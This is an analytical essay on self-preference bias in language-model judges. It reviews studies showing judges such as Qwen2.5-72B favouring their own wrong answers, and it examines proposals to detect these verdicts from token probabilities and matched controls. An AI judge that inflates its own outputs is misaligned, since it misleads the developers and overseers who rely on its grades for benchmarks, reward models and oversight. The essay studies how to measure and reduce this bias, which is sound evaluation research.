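# Using a language model judge's uncertainty to detect and reduce self-preference bias

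## Self-preference in model judges and the idea of using their uncertainty

Self-preference is the tendency of a large language model to favour its own answers when grading. The problem arises because developers now leave much of their grading to such models. Human raters are slow and expensive, and an open-ended request, such as one for a travel post about Hawaii, has no answer key that a program could use to check the reply. A language model used as a grader, called a judge, can read thousands of replies and pick the better of any two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the verdicts of several judges with human votes and found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with people in more than 80% of cases, about as often as people agreed with one another.

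Agreement at that level still leaves room for systematic error, possibly including self-preference. Evaluators might be able to detect this bias from the probabilities that a judge computes before giving its verdict, which most users never look at. The written verdict is the same whether the judge picks its own answer with a probability of 55% or 99%. If self-preference detectably affects these probabilities, an evaluator could use them to find suspect verdicts without asking a human to regrade them.

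### How a model judge reaches a verdict

A judge can score a single answer or compare two answers and name the better one. Most work on self-preference uses the second format, pairwise comparison. The prompt contains the question, the two answers under neutral labels such as A and B, and an instruction to output only the letter of the better answer or, in some prompts, T for a tie. The prompt doesn't identify who wrote either answer. In a test for self-preference, the judge model wrote one of the answers earlier, when it received the same question as an ordinary task. The other answer is the reference response, usually from a different model.

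A language model writes in small units of text called tokens. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then takes the most probable one or draws one at random according to the probabilities. When the prompt asks for a single letter, the verdict is one token naming the winner, and the probability of that token is the verdict probability. Irrelevant tokens usually get a little of the total probability, so researchers rescale the probabilities of the two options to add up to one.

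A judge's verdict often depends on the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, producing pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to each judge in both orders. GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46%, and Claude-v1 in 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favored the answer shown first. The test was deliberately hard, since even a person might see no difference between such answers. Even so, a single verdict in one order is poor evidence of a preference.

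Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by asking twice, with the answers swapped, and counting a win only if the same answer won both times. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) instead averaged the probabilities that the judge gave to its own answer in the two orders. The correction was needed because GPT-4 reversed its choice after a swap in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, in 89%.

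### Self-preference and its early history

Panickssery and colleagues use "self" to mean that the same underlying model wrote the answer and graded it, under two different prompts. They do not claim that the model has any notion of itself. A verdict is self-favouring when the judge picks its own answer. Many such verdicts are correct, since a strong model often does have the better answer.

When a judge wrongly prefers its own answers, the error can affect benchmarks, training and oversight. On a benchmark, a system can climb the ranking because its answers resemble the judge's. The same bias can enter reward modelling, where developers use a model's preferences to train another model, and constitutional AI, where a model gives training feedback by applying a written list of principles. Panickssery and colleagues point out that a reward model that overrates its own kind of text provides weaker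 supervision, and that the error can grow if a model then learns from feedback it generated itself. The bias is a greater concern in automated oversight because people most want model judges for work that is expensive or difficult for humans to check, such as competition mathematics or advanced code, where humans are least likely to notice a biased verdict.

Zheng and colleagues looked for the effect, which they called self-enhancement bias, in 2023 by comparing each model's win rate under a given judge with its win rate under human raters. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Because the data were limited and the differences small, Zheng and colleagues could not determine whether the bias existed. They added that a better experiment would be difficult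 because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

Panickssery and colleagues asked whether a model can recognise its own text, and whether models that do so better also favour their own text more. Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then judged which of two summaries was better and, in response to a separate prompt, which of the two it had written.

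In the pairwise comparisons, the models favoured their own summaries, and their scores suggest that quality alone cannot explain this. As an invented example, suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average probability of 0.7 against those of GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 gives its own summaries 0.6 against those of GPT-4. If the two models agreed about quality, these scores would add up to 1, but they add up to 1.3. The real scores also added up to more than 1 for each pair of models, so on at least some articles both models preferred their own summaries, and they cannot both have been right.

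GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of other models and humans with 73.5% accuracy. After fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%. Self-preference increased roughly linearly with the models' ability to recognize their own summaries.

It is harder to say whether recognition causes the preference. Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, and those models showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference. In another test, they labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary falsely labelled as theirs. The swap made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2. They describe their results only as evidence towards a causal link,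 and they did not check the summaries against an independent measure of quality. Their causal argument also concerns whole models, in that a model that is better at recognising its own text shows a stronger preference for it. A method for catching biased verdicts has to work on individual pairs of summaries. They found a correlation between recognition and preference at that level, but said that their controls could not support a causal claim there.

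Since then, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) has found that much of the self-preference of capable models is deserved, because the answers they prefer are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) has found that, on average, about 90% of the undeserved self-preference disappears after subtracting the judge's votes for other models' bad answers to the same questions. Neither group tested a 2026 frontier model as a judge, so the size of the effect in the newest models is unknown.

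### Probability, entropy and calibration

Suppose a judge compares its own answer with a reference response on two questions. On the first question, it gives its own answer a probability of 0.66 when that answer is shown first and 0.54 when it is shown second, for an average of 0.60. On the second question, the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.96, for an average of 0.97. The judge picks its own answer in both orders on both questions, so the written verdicts would be the same, even though its probabilities on the first question were close to 50/50.

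Entropy measures this closeness as a single number. For a choice between two options, it ranges from 0 bits, when all the probability is on one option, to 1 bit, when the split is fifty-fifty. The first verdict in the example has an entropy of about 0.97 bits and the second about 0.19. The scale is not linear, so a 60-40 split still counts as almost complete uncertainty. Entropy also does not show which option the judge prefers. It is the same whether a judge gives its own answer a probability of 0.97 or 0.03, so it is useful only together with the verdict.

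A judge's high confidence doesn't guarantee that its verdict is right. A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it would be right in about 60% of the verdicts it gives at 0.60 and about 97% of those it gives at 0.97. A judge that is right in only 75% of its verdicts at 0.97 is overconfident. Its probabilities may still be useful if its errors are concentrated among its less confident verdicts, but they can't be read as its actual rate of success.

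Uncertainty of this kind is often called latent, meaning that it is present in the model's probabilities, or in the internal states from which it computes them, but absent from the written verdict. For example, a judge that has to output a single letter cannot also indicate that the choice was close.

### The proposal and its origin

The proposal is to use a judge's latent uncertainty to detect and reduce self-preference. An evaluator runs the judge as usual and stores the probability of each verdict. The evaluator then flags the self-favouring verdicts whose uncertainty matches the pattern of biased ones. A flagged verdict can be dropped, or the evaluator can put the question to the judge again in another form or pass it to a different judge or a person. The method is attractive because the judge already computes these probabilities, while human labels cost money for every comparison and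 are hardest to get on exactly the tasks for which people want automated judges.

Recent papers describe the parts of this idea more clearly than the idea itself. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues read the judge's confidence from its token probabilities, but they used it to measure how strong self-preference was, not to decide which verdicts to trust. As a countermeasure, they considered hiding who wrote the texts.

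Chen and colleagues come closer to this idea in their recommendations for evaluators. They recommend testing how well a model performs a task before using it to judge that task, using more capable judges, having the judge reason step by step before its verdict, and routing each question to the model that is strongest in its field. They also suggest that scarce human reviewers concentrate on judges known to struggle with a type of task, or on "particularly challenging instances where self-preference bias is most likely to emerge". An uncertainty flag would also select cases for human review, but Chen and colleagues would select them by the difficulty of the question and the judge's track record. They do not suggest using the judge's probabilities, and their own measures count only verdicts.

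Roytburg and colleagues focus on uncertainty, but as a source of error in measuring self-preference bias. A judge that could not solve a problem may be unsure which of two answers to it is better, and may then pick its own wrong answer by chance, which inflates the measured bias. Their aim is to subtract this effect, which gives anyone building a remedy cleaner data. They compute the entropy of the judges' votes in an analysis they call preliminary, but they do not propose entropy as a detector of biased verdicts, and they expressly leave the diagnosis of a judge's uncertainty to existing research on uncertainty in language models and to future work. The detector is best read as an extension of these papers, whose results do not test it.

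The detector can work only if the judge's uncertainty on biased verdicts differs from its uncertainty on both sound verdicts and ordinary mistakes.

The first assumption is plausible. If the reference response is visibly better but something about the judge's own text pulls the other way, the two influences may partly cancel and leave the probability near 0.5. A strong enough pull, however, would produce a confident verdict, and there are signs of that too. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to recognise its own summaries, its pairwise judgments became more confident. Chen and colleagues describe stronger models as overconfident in their own wrong answers. Their evidence is that Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba and the best performer among their judges, chose its own wrong solution over a correct one in 86% of such cases on a set of mathematics problems. The judge could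 have produced that rate with a probability of 0.55 behind each verdict or with 0.99, and a detector that relies on uncertainty would fail only in the second case.

The second assumption seems to me the more doubtful of the two. Roytburg and colleagues explain why by comparing the judge to a student who may simply guess on a multiple-choice question they could not have answered unaided. A judge that guesses between its own wrong answer and a better one will pick its own about half the time, with high entropy and no favouritism. Flagging uncertain verdicts would catch these guesses, and discarding them could well make the judge more accurate, but that would not show that self-preference had gone down. Roytburg and colleagues warn that interventions that do not separate guessing from favouritism "risk catching the wrong culprit". The remedies also differ, since hiding who wrote an answer may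 help against favouritism but does nothing for a judge that cannot do the mathematics.

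## Deciding which self-favouring verdicts are wrong

Testing a detector of biased verdicts requires a set of verdicts already sorted into right and wrong. The sorting uses an oracle label, an outside judgement of which of the two answers is better, which may come from an answer key, code tests, human raters or other models. A self-favouring verdict is legitimate self-preference if the judge's own answer is labelled better, and harmful self-preference, which some papers call illegitimate, if the reference response is. The judge outputs the same letter in both cases, so no one can tell them apart without the label.

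### Why a raw win rate misleads

The easiest figure to compute is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues computed it for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model picked its own solution over that of Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, on 86.4% of the problems, but over GPT-4o's on only 15.8%. Across 11 judges, the share rose with the judge's own accuracy on the task, as it should, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 on three benchmarks.

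A model that rates its own answers higher than a rival does may still be underrating them by the standard of outside judges. In *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B answered the same open-ended requests and then judged the resulting pairs. Qwen gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, while Llama gave them 50.0%, which looks like mild favouritism by Qwen. But a panel of three unrelated models gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, slightly more than Qwen did.

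The same problem appears with newer models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compares the scores ten judges gave their own selections with those they gave other models' selections. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 favoured its own selections by the largest margin, but nearly every judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. Once the analysis controlled for quality, the judges showed no significant self-preference on average, although they differed a good deal from one another.

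Scores on a scale are also hard to interpret because some judges mark more strictly than others. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical evaluation, a GPT judge called Terra ranked its own answer above 93.7% of competing answers. Yet on a measure that compares the points different judges give to the same answer, Terra had the most negative self-bias of any judge, at −0.75 on a five-point scale. A strict judge could produce both results by marking its own answers down and other answers down further. The study therefore relies mainly on ranks, which do not depend on how strictly a judge marks.

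A misleading win rate can also hide a real bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) warns that evaluators may deploy a biased judge because they assume a capable model must be objective.

### Labels from answer keys and code tests

Chen, Wei and colleagues avoided the problem by using tasks with checkable answers. Besides MATH500, they used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, and MBPP+ programming tasks, which use test cases to check whether the code works. Their 11 judges came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families and had 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, from Llama-3.2-1B up to GPT-4o. Earlier studies often gave different judges different opponents, which made the judges' rates hard to compare.

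The judges saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. If a judge gave the same verdict both times, Chen, Wei and colleagues kept it. If the judge declared a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other, they kept the winner. If it picked different winners, they recorded a tie.

To measure the bias, they kept only the questions on which exactly one of the two answers was correct. When both are right or both are wrong, the key cannot show which is better, and a preference may simply reflect style. From the remaining cases they computed the harmful self-preference propensity, or HSPP:

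HSPP = (1/7) · (h₁/n₁ + h₂/n₂ + … + h₇/n₇)

For each opponent, n is the number of questions that the opponent answered correctly and the judge answered wrongly, and h is the number of those on which the judge still picked its own answer. The formula therefore leaves out every case in which the judge was right to prefer its own answer.

Qwen2.5-72B's 86% rate on mathematics problems is its propensity on MATH500, and its figure for MMLU was 73%. Each figure is an average of the rates against seven opponents, weighted equally however few cases each opponent contributes. On MATH500 the judge picked its own wrong answer every time against five opponents, but only 53.3% of the time against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral-Small, the two opponents it beat least often. On MMLU the rates ran from 20.7% against GPT-4o to 100% against Llama-3.2-1B. A weak opponent rarely solves a problem that a 72-billion-parameter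 model gets wrong, so some of the 100% rates probably come from very few problems. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the MATH500 experiment, they listed only 20 incorrect examples for this judge, and it gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1%.

The handling of ties is also unclear. Against GPT-4o, the smallest Qwen judge picked its own answer on six of the 500 MATH500 problems (1.2%). Its reported propensity is 36.3%, but no fraction with a numerator of six or less rounds to that figure. The propensities must therefore come from different verdicts or a different rule, perhaps one that did not allow ties. This matters when reusing the measure, because a judge that often declares ties will look much less biased if ties count as verdicts against its own answer.

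Chen, Wei and colleagues mainly found that stronger judges are wrong less often but favour themselves more when they are wrong. In the Qwen family, this propensity on MATH500 rose from 57.5% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 86.2% for the largest. On MMLU, it rose from 30.1% for Llama-3.2-3B to 73.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. But those two Llama models differed by less than two points on MATH500, the two Gemma judges were almost level on MMLU, and the correlation on MBPP+ was weaker. These judges gave their verdicts without reasoning, and the propensity was generally lower when they reasoned first.

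Chen, Wei and colleagues used the legitimate self-preference ratio, the share of a judge's self-favouring verdicts that are correct, to show that capable judges' self-preference is mostly justified. For Qwen2.5-72B, the ratio was about 97% on MATH500 and 84% on MMLU. A judge can have both a high ratio and a high harmful propensity, because the ratio is a share of all its self-favouring verdicts, while harmful propensity is a share of the problems where its own answer is wrong and the other is correct. Suppose exactly one of two answers is correct on each of 200 problems, and the judge's own is correct on 190. The judge picks its own answer on 180 of those 190 and on 8 of the other 10. Its harmful propensity is 80%, but 180 of its 188 self-favouring verdicts, or about 96%, are correct.

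A detector trained on such data would have very few harmful verdicts to learn from. Harmful verdicts are more common when the judge compares its own answers with those of a stronger model. Against GPT-4o on MMLU, only 45% of Qwen2.5-72B's self-favouring verdicts were correct, and the rest were harmful.

An answer key shows only whether the final answer is correct, but the prompts for MATH500 and MMLU asked the judges to assess the "quality" of the answers. A judge might choose its own clear, well-argued solution with a slip in the last line over a muddled one that reached the right number. Labels based on the key would count that verdict as harmful self-preference, although the judge may have been weighing clarity or argument, which the key does not measure. The code prompt avoided most of this ambiguity by asking which function was more accurate.

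It is also uncertain whether results from checkable tasks carry over to essays or advice, where evaluators need a model judge more. Chen, Wei and colleagues expect them to. They argue that self-preference comes from a model's design and training, which stay the same when the task changes, and that even a persuasive essay contains facts and logic that someone can check. Both arguments are reasonable, but the experiments did not test them.

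### Labels from other models

For open-ended tasks, Chen, Wang and colleagues replaced the answer key with a panel of three "gold judges" (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3). The panel voted on answers to 500 examples from each of three collections: general instructions from AlpacaEval, German-to-English translations from WMT19, and questions from TruthfulQA that test whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The judges in the main experiments came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, to avoid having a gold judge grade a closely related model.

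Their measure, the DBG score, is the win rate that a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate that the panel gives the same answers. The reasoning behind it starts from a simple model of a verdict. Let δ be the difference in quality between the judge's answer and the reference response, and let b be the extra credit that the judge gives its own work. The judge then prefers its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. An unbiased judge would prefer it with probability σ(δ). The DBG score is the average difference:

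DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

Unlike a raw win rate, the score is zero whenever b is zero, however good the judge's answers are. But it still depends on how closely matched the opponent is, because the sigmoid is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. If the two answers are equally good, b = 0.5 raises the judge's probability by 12 points, from 0.50 to 0.62. If the judge's answer is already far better, with δ = 3, the same b adds only about 2 points. Two judges with equal favouritism can therefore get quite different scores if only one has a closely matched opponent.

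Chen, Wang and colleagues found less bias in larger models. When they paired Qwen2.5 judges of several sizes with Llama-3.1-70B on AlpacaEval, the bias score was 41.7% for the 0.5-billion-parameter judge and 2.1% for the 14-billion-parameter one. This is compatible with the finding that harmful self-preference grows with capability, because the two measures capture different things, as the decomposition below shows.

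The panel is the weak point, because averaging three models removes their individual biases only if those biases point in different directions. If all three prefer long or confident answers, the vote preserves that preference. Chen, Wang and colleagues limited the length of the answers for this reason, but they acknowledge that other biases, such as a preference for answers that cite an authority, may remain. They also left out the best available models because of their cost.

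They checked the panel against human annotators on 100 instructions, using answers from Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The panel gave the larger model a win rate of 66%, close to the humans' 63%. But the panel and the humans agreed on only 74% of individual pairs, and two raters with those win rates would agree on about 54% by chance. Some of the disagreement must come from the humans, who also disagree with one another on such tasks. The panel's labels seem adequate for estimating a judge's average bias, because errors in opposite directions cancel out, but a detector needs the right label on each pair.

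Suppose a judge's own answer is truly better in 60 of 100 comparisons, and the judge picks its own answer in 54 of those 60 and in 16 of the other 40. Those 16 verdicts are harmful. If 26% of the labels are wrong at random, about 12 of the 16 harmful verdicts keep the correct label, while about 14 of the 54 sound ones are mislabelled as harmful. More than half of the verdicts labelled harmful would then be sound. In practice, the errors probably fall mostly on pairs of similar quality, where a judge is also likely to be unsure. An uncertainty detector could then appear to find harmful verdicts because it was finding doubtful labels.

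Roytburg and colleagues, who reused these data, measured agreement between the gold judges using kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They found values between 0.60 and 0.68 for the three pairs of models, which they consider high, but they warn against treating the labels as a definitive standard and recommend human labels for future work. Agreement between models is weak evidence of accuracy, since models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

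Labels can also be biased when they come from a model in the same family as the judge. In their tests on news summaries, Roytburg and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges and took the labels from GPT-5, after tuning its prompt on a small set of human judgments. If GPT-5 favours summaries written by other GPT models, its labels would hide some of the harmful verdicts that the experiment was meant to find. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) report a similar problem in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. For medical conversations, their reference was a majority vote of five models, which included a member of every model family under test. The reference therefore contained some of the bias, and they conclude that it understates self-preference. Their other tasks used labels that don't depend on a model's judgment, such as unit tests for code and program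 checks on instructions like "no commas".

Evaluators would prefer to do without labels. According to *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, the field had not yet established a method that separates ability from bias without gold labels or human annotation. Until such a method proves reliable, evaluators must choose between accurate labels on a narrow range of tasks and noisier labels on the tasks that matter more in practice.

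### Splitting the bias into its parts

Roytburg and colleagues provide a formula that connects these measurements. It uses the probability that a judge gives to its own answer, averaged over both orders, and needs three quantities:

- Acc is the share of comparisons in which the oracle label goes to the judge's own answer. It describes how good the judge's answers are against the reference, and has nothing to do with how well it grades.
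- LSP, for legitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge gives its own answer when that answer is better.
- ILSP, for illegitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge gives its own answer when that answer is worse.

The judge's average probability for its own answer, over all comparisons, is Acc·LSP + (1 − Acc)·ILSP. The bias is the amount by which this exceeds the share of comparisons that the judge deserved to win, which is Acc. Subtracting Acc and rearranging gives:

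Bias = (1 − Acc)·ILSP − Acc·(1 − LSP)

Roytburg and colleagues call the first term unearned credit and the second unrecognized merit. A judge with Acc = 0.6, LSP = 0.9 and ILSP = 0.4 has unearned credit of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and unrecognized merit of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so its bias is 0.10. It gives its own answers an average win probability of 0.70, but they deserve to win 60% of the time.

Because the formula subtracts one kind of error from the other, a small result can hide many bad verdicts. If the same judge had an ILSP of 0.15, both terms would equal 0.06 and the bias would be zero, but the judge would still sometimes prefer its own answer when it was worse. Roytburg and colleagues therefore use ILSP as the measure of harm. They treat it as the counterpart of Chen, Wei and colleagues' propensity, but ILSP averages probabilities while the propensity counts verdicts. A judge that gave each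 of its wrong answers a probability of 0.55 would have an ILSP of 0.55 and a propensity of 100%.

The formula also explains why larger models can look better on one measure and worse on another. A strong judge with Acc = 0.95, LSP = 0.97 and ILSP = 0.86 nearly always backs its own mistakes, but it makes so few that its bias is only about 0.01. A weak judge with Acc = 0.2 and both LSP and ILSP at 0.5 has a bias of 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. The DBG score is an overall difference of this kind, so it falls as models improve and make fewer mistakes. The harmful propensity is calculated only from the mistakes, so it can rise even as the DBG score falls.

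The weak judge in this example is guessing, so its ILSP of 0.5 involves no favouritism. Its overall bias is 0.5 − Acc, so it appears to favour itself if its answers usually lose and to be biased against itself if they usually win. The level expected from guessing also depends on the scoring rule. If a win requires the same choice in both orders, a judge that chooses between two answers at random gives its own answer the win only a quarter of the time.

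Real judges come close to this. In the data that Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed, the Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters gave its own losing answers to AlpacaEval requests an average probability of 49.8% against Llama-3.1-70B, almost the same as a coin toss. Yet its DBG score was 41.7%, which looks like extreme favouritism. An oracle label can establish that such a judge was wrong to pick its own answer, but testing whether authorship influenced the choice requires a matched control, in which an equally bad answer by another model replaces the judge's own.

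## Separating favouritism from guessing on hard questions

Roytburg and colleagues build the matched control into a test they call the Evaluator Quality Baseline. They take the questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than the reference response, then have the judge compare the same reference response with another model's answer that was also worse. The question is equally hard, but neither answer is the judge's own.

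### How the matched control works

Suppose the correct answer to a mathematics problem is 12. The reference response gives 12, the judge's own solution gives 15, and a third model's solution gives 18. The judge compares its own solution with the reference response in both orders, then does the same with the third model's solution. If it gives each wrong solution a probability of 0.5, it shows no favouritism. If it gives its own solution 0.7 and the other one 0.5, the extra 0.2 must come from some difference between the two wrong solutions, possibly authorship.

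For each question x, the test computes a difference:

Δ(x) = s_own(x) − s_control(x)

Here s_own is the probability the judge assigns to its own worse answer when comparing it with the reference response, and s_control is the probability it assigns to the matched control when comparing it with the same reference. Both are averages over the two orders. If several other models also gave worse answers, Roytburg and colleagues average the judge's probabilities for those answers. The excess self-preference is the mean of Δ over all questions.

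A small excess could arise by chance, so they run a paired t-test, which divides the mean by its standard error:

t = mean(Δ) / √(Var(Δ) / N)

N is the number of questions, and Var(Δ) measures how much Δ varies between them. The test is paired because both probabilities concern the same question. If a question is so confusing that the judge gives any wrong answer a high probability, both probabilities rise, and the effect of the confusion cancels out in the difference.

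An invented example with five questions shows the arithmetic:

| Question | Judge's own worse answer | Matched control | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.09 |

The judge gives its own worse answers an average probability of 0.66, compared with 0.57 for other models' worse answers. Only the difference of 9 percentage points suggests favouritism, so the 0.66 alone would overstate it. The difference has a standard error of about 2.9 points, which gives a t of about 3.1. Without any favouritism, a t that high would turn up in about 2% of such samples.

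On question 2, the judge slightly prefers its own answer even though that answer is worse, so the verdict is harmful. But Δ is zero, which makes the verdict look like an ordinary mistake.

### How much self-preference remains

Roytburg and colleagues applied the test to 16 models on nine datasets, rebuilding four earlier experiments. They took the mathematics, knowledge and coding tasks from Chen, Wei and colleagues, the open-ended tasks from Chen, Wang and colleagues, the news summaries from Panickssery and colleagues, and the QuALITY reading-comprehension test from Mahbub and Feng's work on hiding authorship. They report 37,448 evaluation pairs in total. The cases relevant here, in which the judge's own answer was worse, add up to about 23,400 in their results table. Three quarters of these come from AlpacaEval and QuALITY, and only 773 come from MATH500.

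The results vary widely by judge and task. In the selection below, all figures except the number of cases are percentages or percentage points, and the control column is the judge's own figure minus the excess.

| Judge and task | Own worse answer | Matched control | Excess | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.9 | 37.6 | −4.7 | 129 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 | 58 |
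| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AlpacaEval | 22.3 | 10.4 | 11.9 | 873 |
| GPT-4, XSUM | 47.2 | 70.0 | −22.8 | 104 |

Llama-3.1-8B did not favour its own wrong solutions on MATH500. It gave them a probability of nearly a third, and gave other models' wrong solutions slightly more. Llama-3.3-70B gave other models' wrong answers on MMLU an average probability of 42.1%, but gave its own a much higher one. The tiny Qwen model had a high DBG score of 41.7%, but it gave its own losing answers and other models' losing answers almost the same probability, as a judge that guesses would.

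On AlpacaEval, the uncorrected figure makes the larger of two Qwen judges look fairer, even though its excess is higher. The probability the judges give their own worse answers falls from 49.8% at 0.5 billion parameters to 22.3% at 32 billion, while the excess rises from about zero to 11.9 points. The larger judge rejects most bad answers, but it gives its own about twice the probability it gives other models'. On MMLU, the excess rises at every step in the Qwen family, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. In this family, therefore, the pattern that Chen, Wei and colleagues reported, of stronger judges favouring themselves more when they are wrong, remains after the control is applied.

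On MATH500, by contrast, seven of the 11 judges had an excess of zero or less, and only the two largest Qwen models had a statistically significant excess. Roytburg and colleagues were surprised that so much more of the self-preference remained on MMLU, which also has objectively correct answers. They suggest that training may lead models to favour certain ways of arguing.

### Small samples and statistical significance

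Qwen2.5-72B made so few mistakes on MATH500 that its 20-point excess is based on only 20 cases. If these cases are independent, the reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 30 points. The judge probably does favour itself on this task, but 20 cases are too few to tell whether the effect is moderate or very large. The excess ranges from 4.9 points against Mistral-7B to 38.8 against GPT-3.5, and some of these figures must come from very few problems. This problem will get worse as judges improve, because they will make fewer mistakes to study.

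Small samples also make it risky to treat a non-significant result as a sign of fairness. Qwen2.5-7B had an excess of 9.4 points on MATH500, but with only 29 cases the result narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.051). Llama-3.1-8B had an excess of only 1.0 point on the coding task, but it was significant (p = 0.014). The first excess is more worrying for anyone choosing between these judges. Of the 54 combinations of judge and task, 28 had a significant excess, which is why Roytburg and colleagues say that about half of the earlier findings survive.

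### Whether the controls really match

The matched control has the same oracle label as the judge's own answer, but the label has only two values, so an answer slightly worse than the reference response gets the same label as nonsense. If the judge's own mistakes tend to be less serious than those in the controls, a fair judge will score them higher, and the test will wrongly show favouritism. The test will hide favouritism if the controls are the better answers.

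The news summaries probably show the second problem. On XSUM, GPT-4 gave its own worse summaries a probability of 47.2% and the controls 70.0%. The controls came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all released more than a year after GPT-4, and GPT-4 preferred their summaries to the references that the oracle had labelled better. Those summaries may have been good ones that lost narrowly, or the labels may have been wrong. Either way, the negative excess is weak evidence that GPT-4 is biased against its own text.

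Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that a control could be much better or worse than the judge's answer, and they checked for this in several ways. Judges with high win rates against the reference tended to have controls from models with high win rates (correlation 0.85). This suggests that the models were similar in average ability, but it doesn't show that the individual answers match in quality. They also repeated the analysis without controls from the judge's own family, because a judge that favours its relatives would give those controls extra credit. This changed the average difference by only about 0.3 percentage points. Using more controls for each question also had little effect.

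Another check addresses a problem that the example of 12, 15 and 18 doesn't show. A judge whose own answer is 15 may prefer a solution that ends in 15, whoever wrote it. Its own solution always matches the answer it reached earlier, and the control often doesn't. The excess may therefore measure a preference for the judge's wrong answer, which hiding the author's identity would not change. Roytburg and colleagues reran the mathematics, knowledge and coding tasks using only controls with the same wrong final answer as the judge. In a separate run, they used only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy as controls.

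The judges with the clearest bias kept some of it. Averaged over the three tasks, the excess for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 12.8 points to 7.9 in both runs. For Llama-3.3-70B it rose from 4.4 points to 13.5 with the same wrong answer, but fell to 2.1 with the two closest models. For Qwen2.5-32B it stayed near 12 points in one run and dropped to 3.9 in the other. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that their results hold whichever controls they use. That seems too strong, since the excess changed sign for four of the 11 judges in at least one of the runs, although all four stayed within 7 points of zero. The figures in this check also don't agree with the main results. Gemma-2-27B averages −6.8 points here with all controls included, but has a positive excess on each of the three tasks in the main table.

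### What the 89.6% figure means

Roytburg and colleagues state that evaluator uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. To get this number, they compute for each judge and task how far the corrected figure falls below the original one, as a share of the original. Because the corrected figure is the judge's own figure minus the control, the calculation simplifies:

relative reduction = (s_own − excess) / s_own = s_control / s_own

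The reduction is thus the judge's support for other models' worse answers divided by its support for its own worse answers. In the invented example it is 0.57/0.66, or 86%, although the judge favours itself by 9 points. Even an extreme bias would give a high ratio. Suppose a judge always picks its own worse answer with certainty but gives other models' worse answers a probability of 0.5. This is the strongest possible self-preference, yet the measure would attribute half of it to uncertainty.

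The ratio also exceeds 100% whenever the control does better than the judge's own answer, which happened in 20 of the 54 combinations. Averaging lets these combinations cancel real favouritism in others. On MMLU, the reduction was 167.4% for Llama-3.2-3B and 64.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. Their average, about 116%, would suggest that no self-preference remained, although Llama-3.3-70B had the largest excess in the table. Averaging also gives the 20 cases for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500 the same weight as the 2,341 cases for Llama-3.1-8B on QuALITY.

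The published table gives a mean reduction of 93.5% over all 54 combinations. Without the four for news summaries, the mean is about 89.5%, so the headline figure probably excludes them. Across the remaining 50 combinations, the excess averages just under 5 percentage points and ranges from −12.6 to 23.3. This average and range are more useful than the percentage reduction to an evaluator who wants to know how much a judge might distort a comparison.

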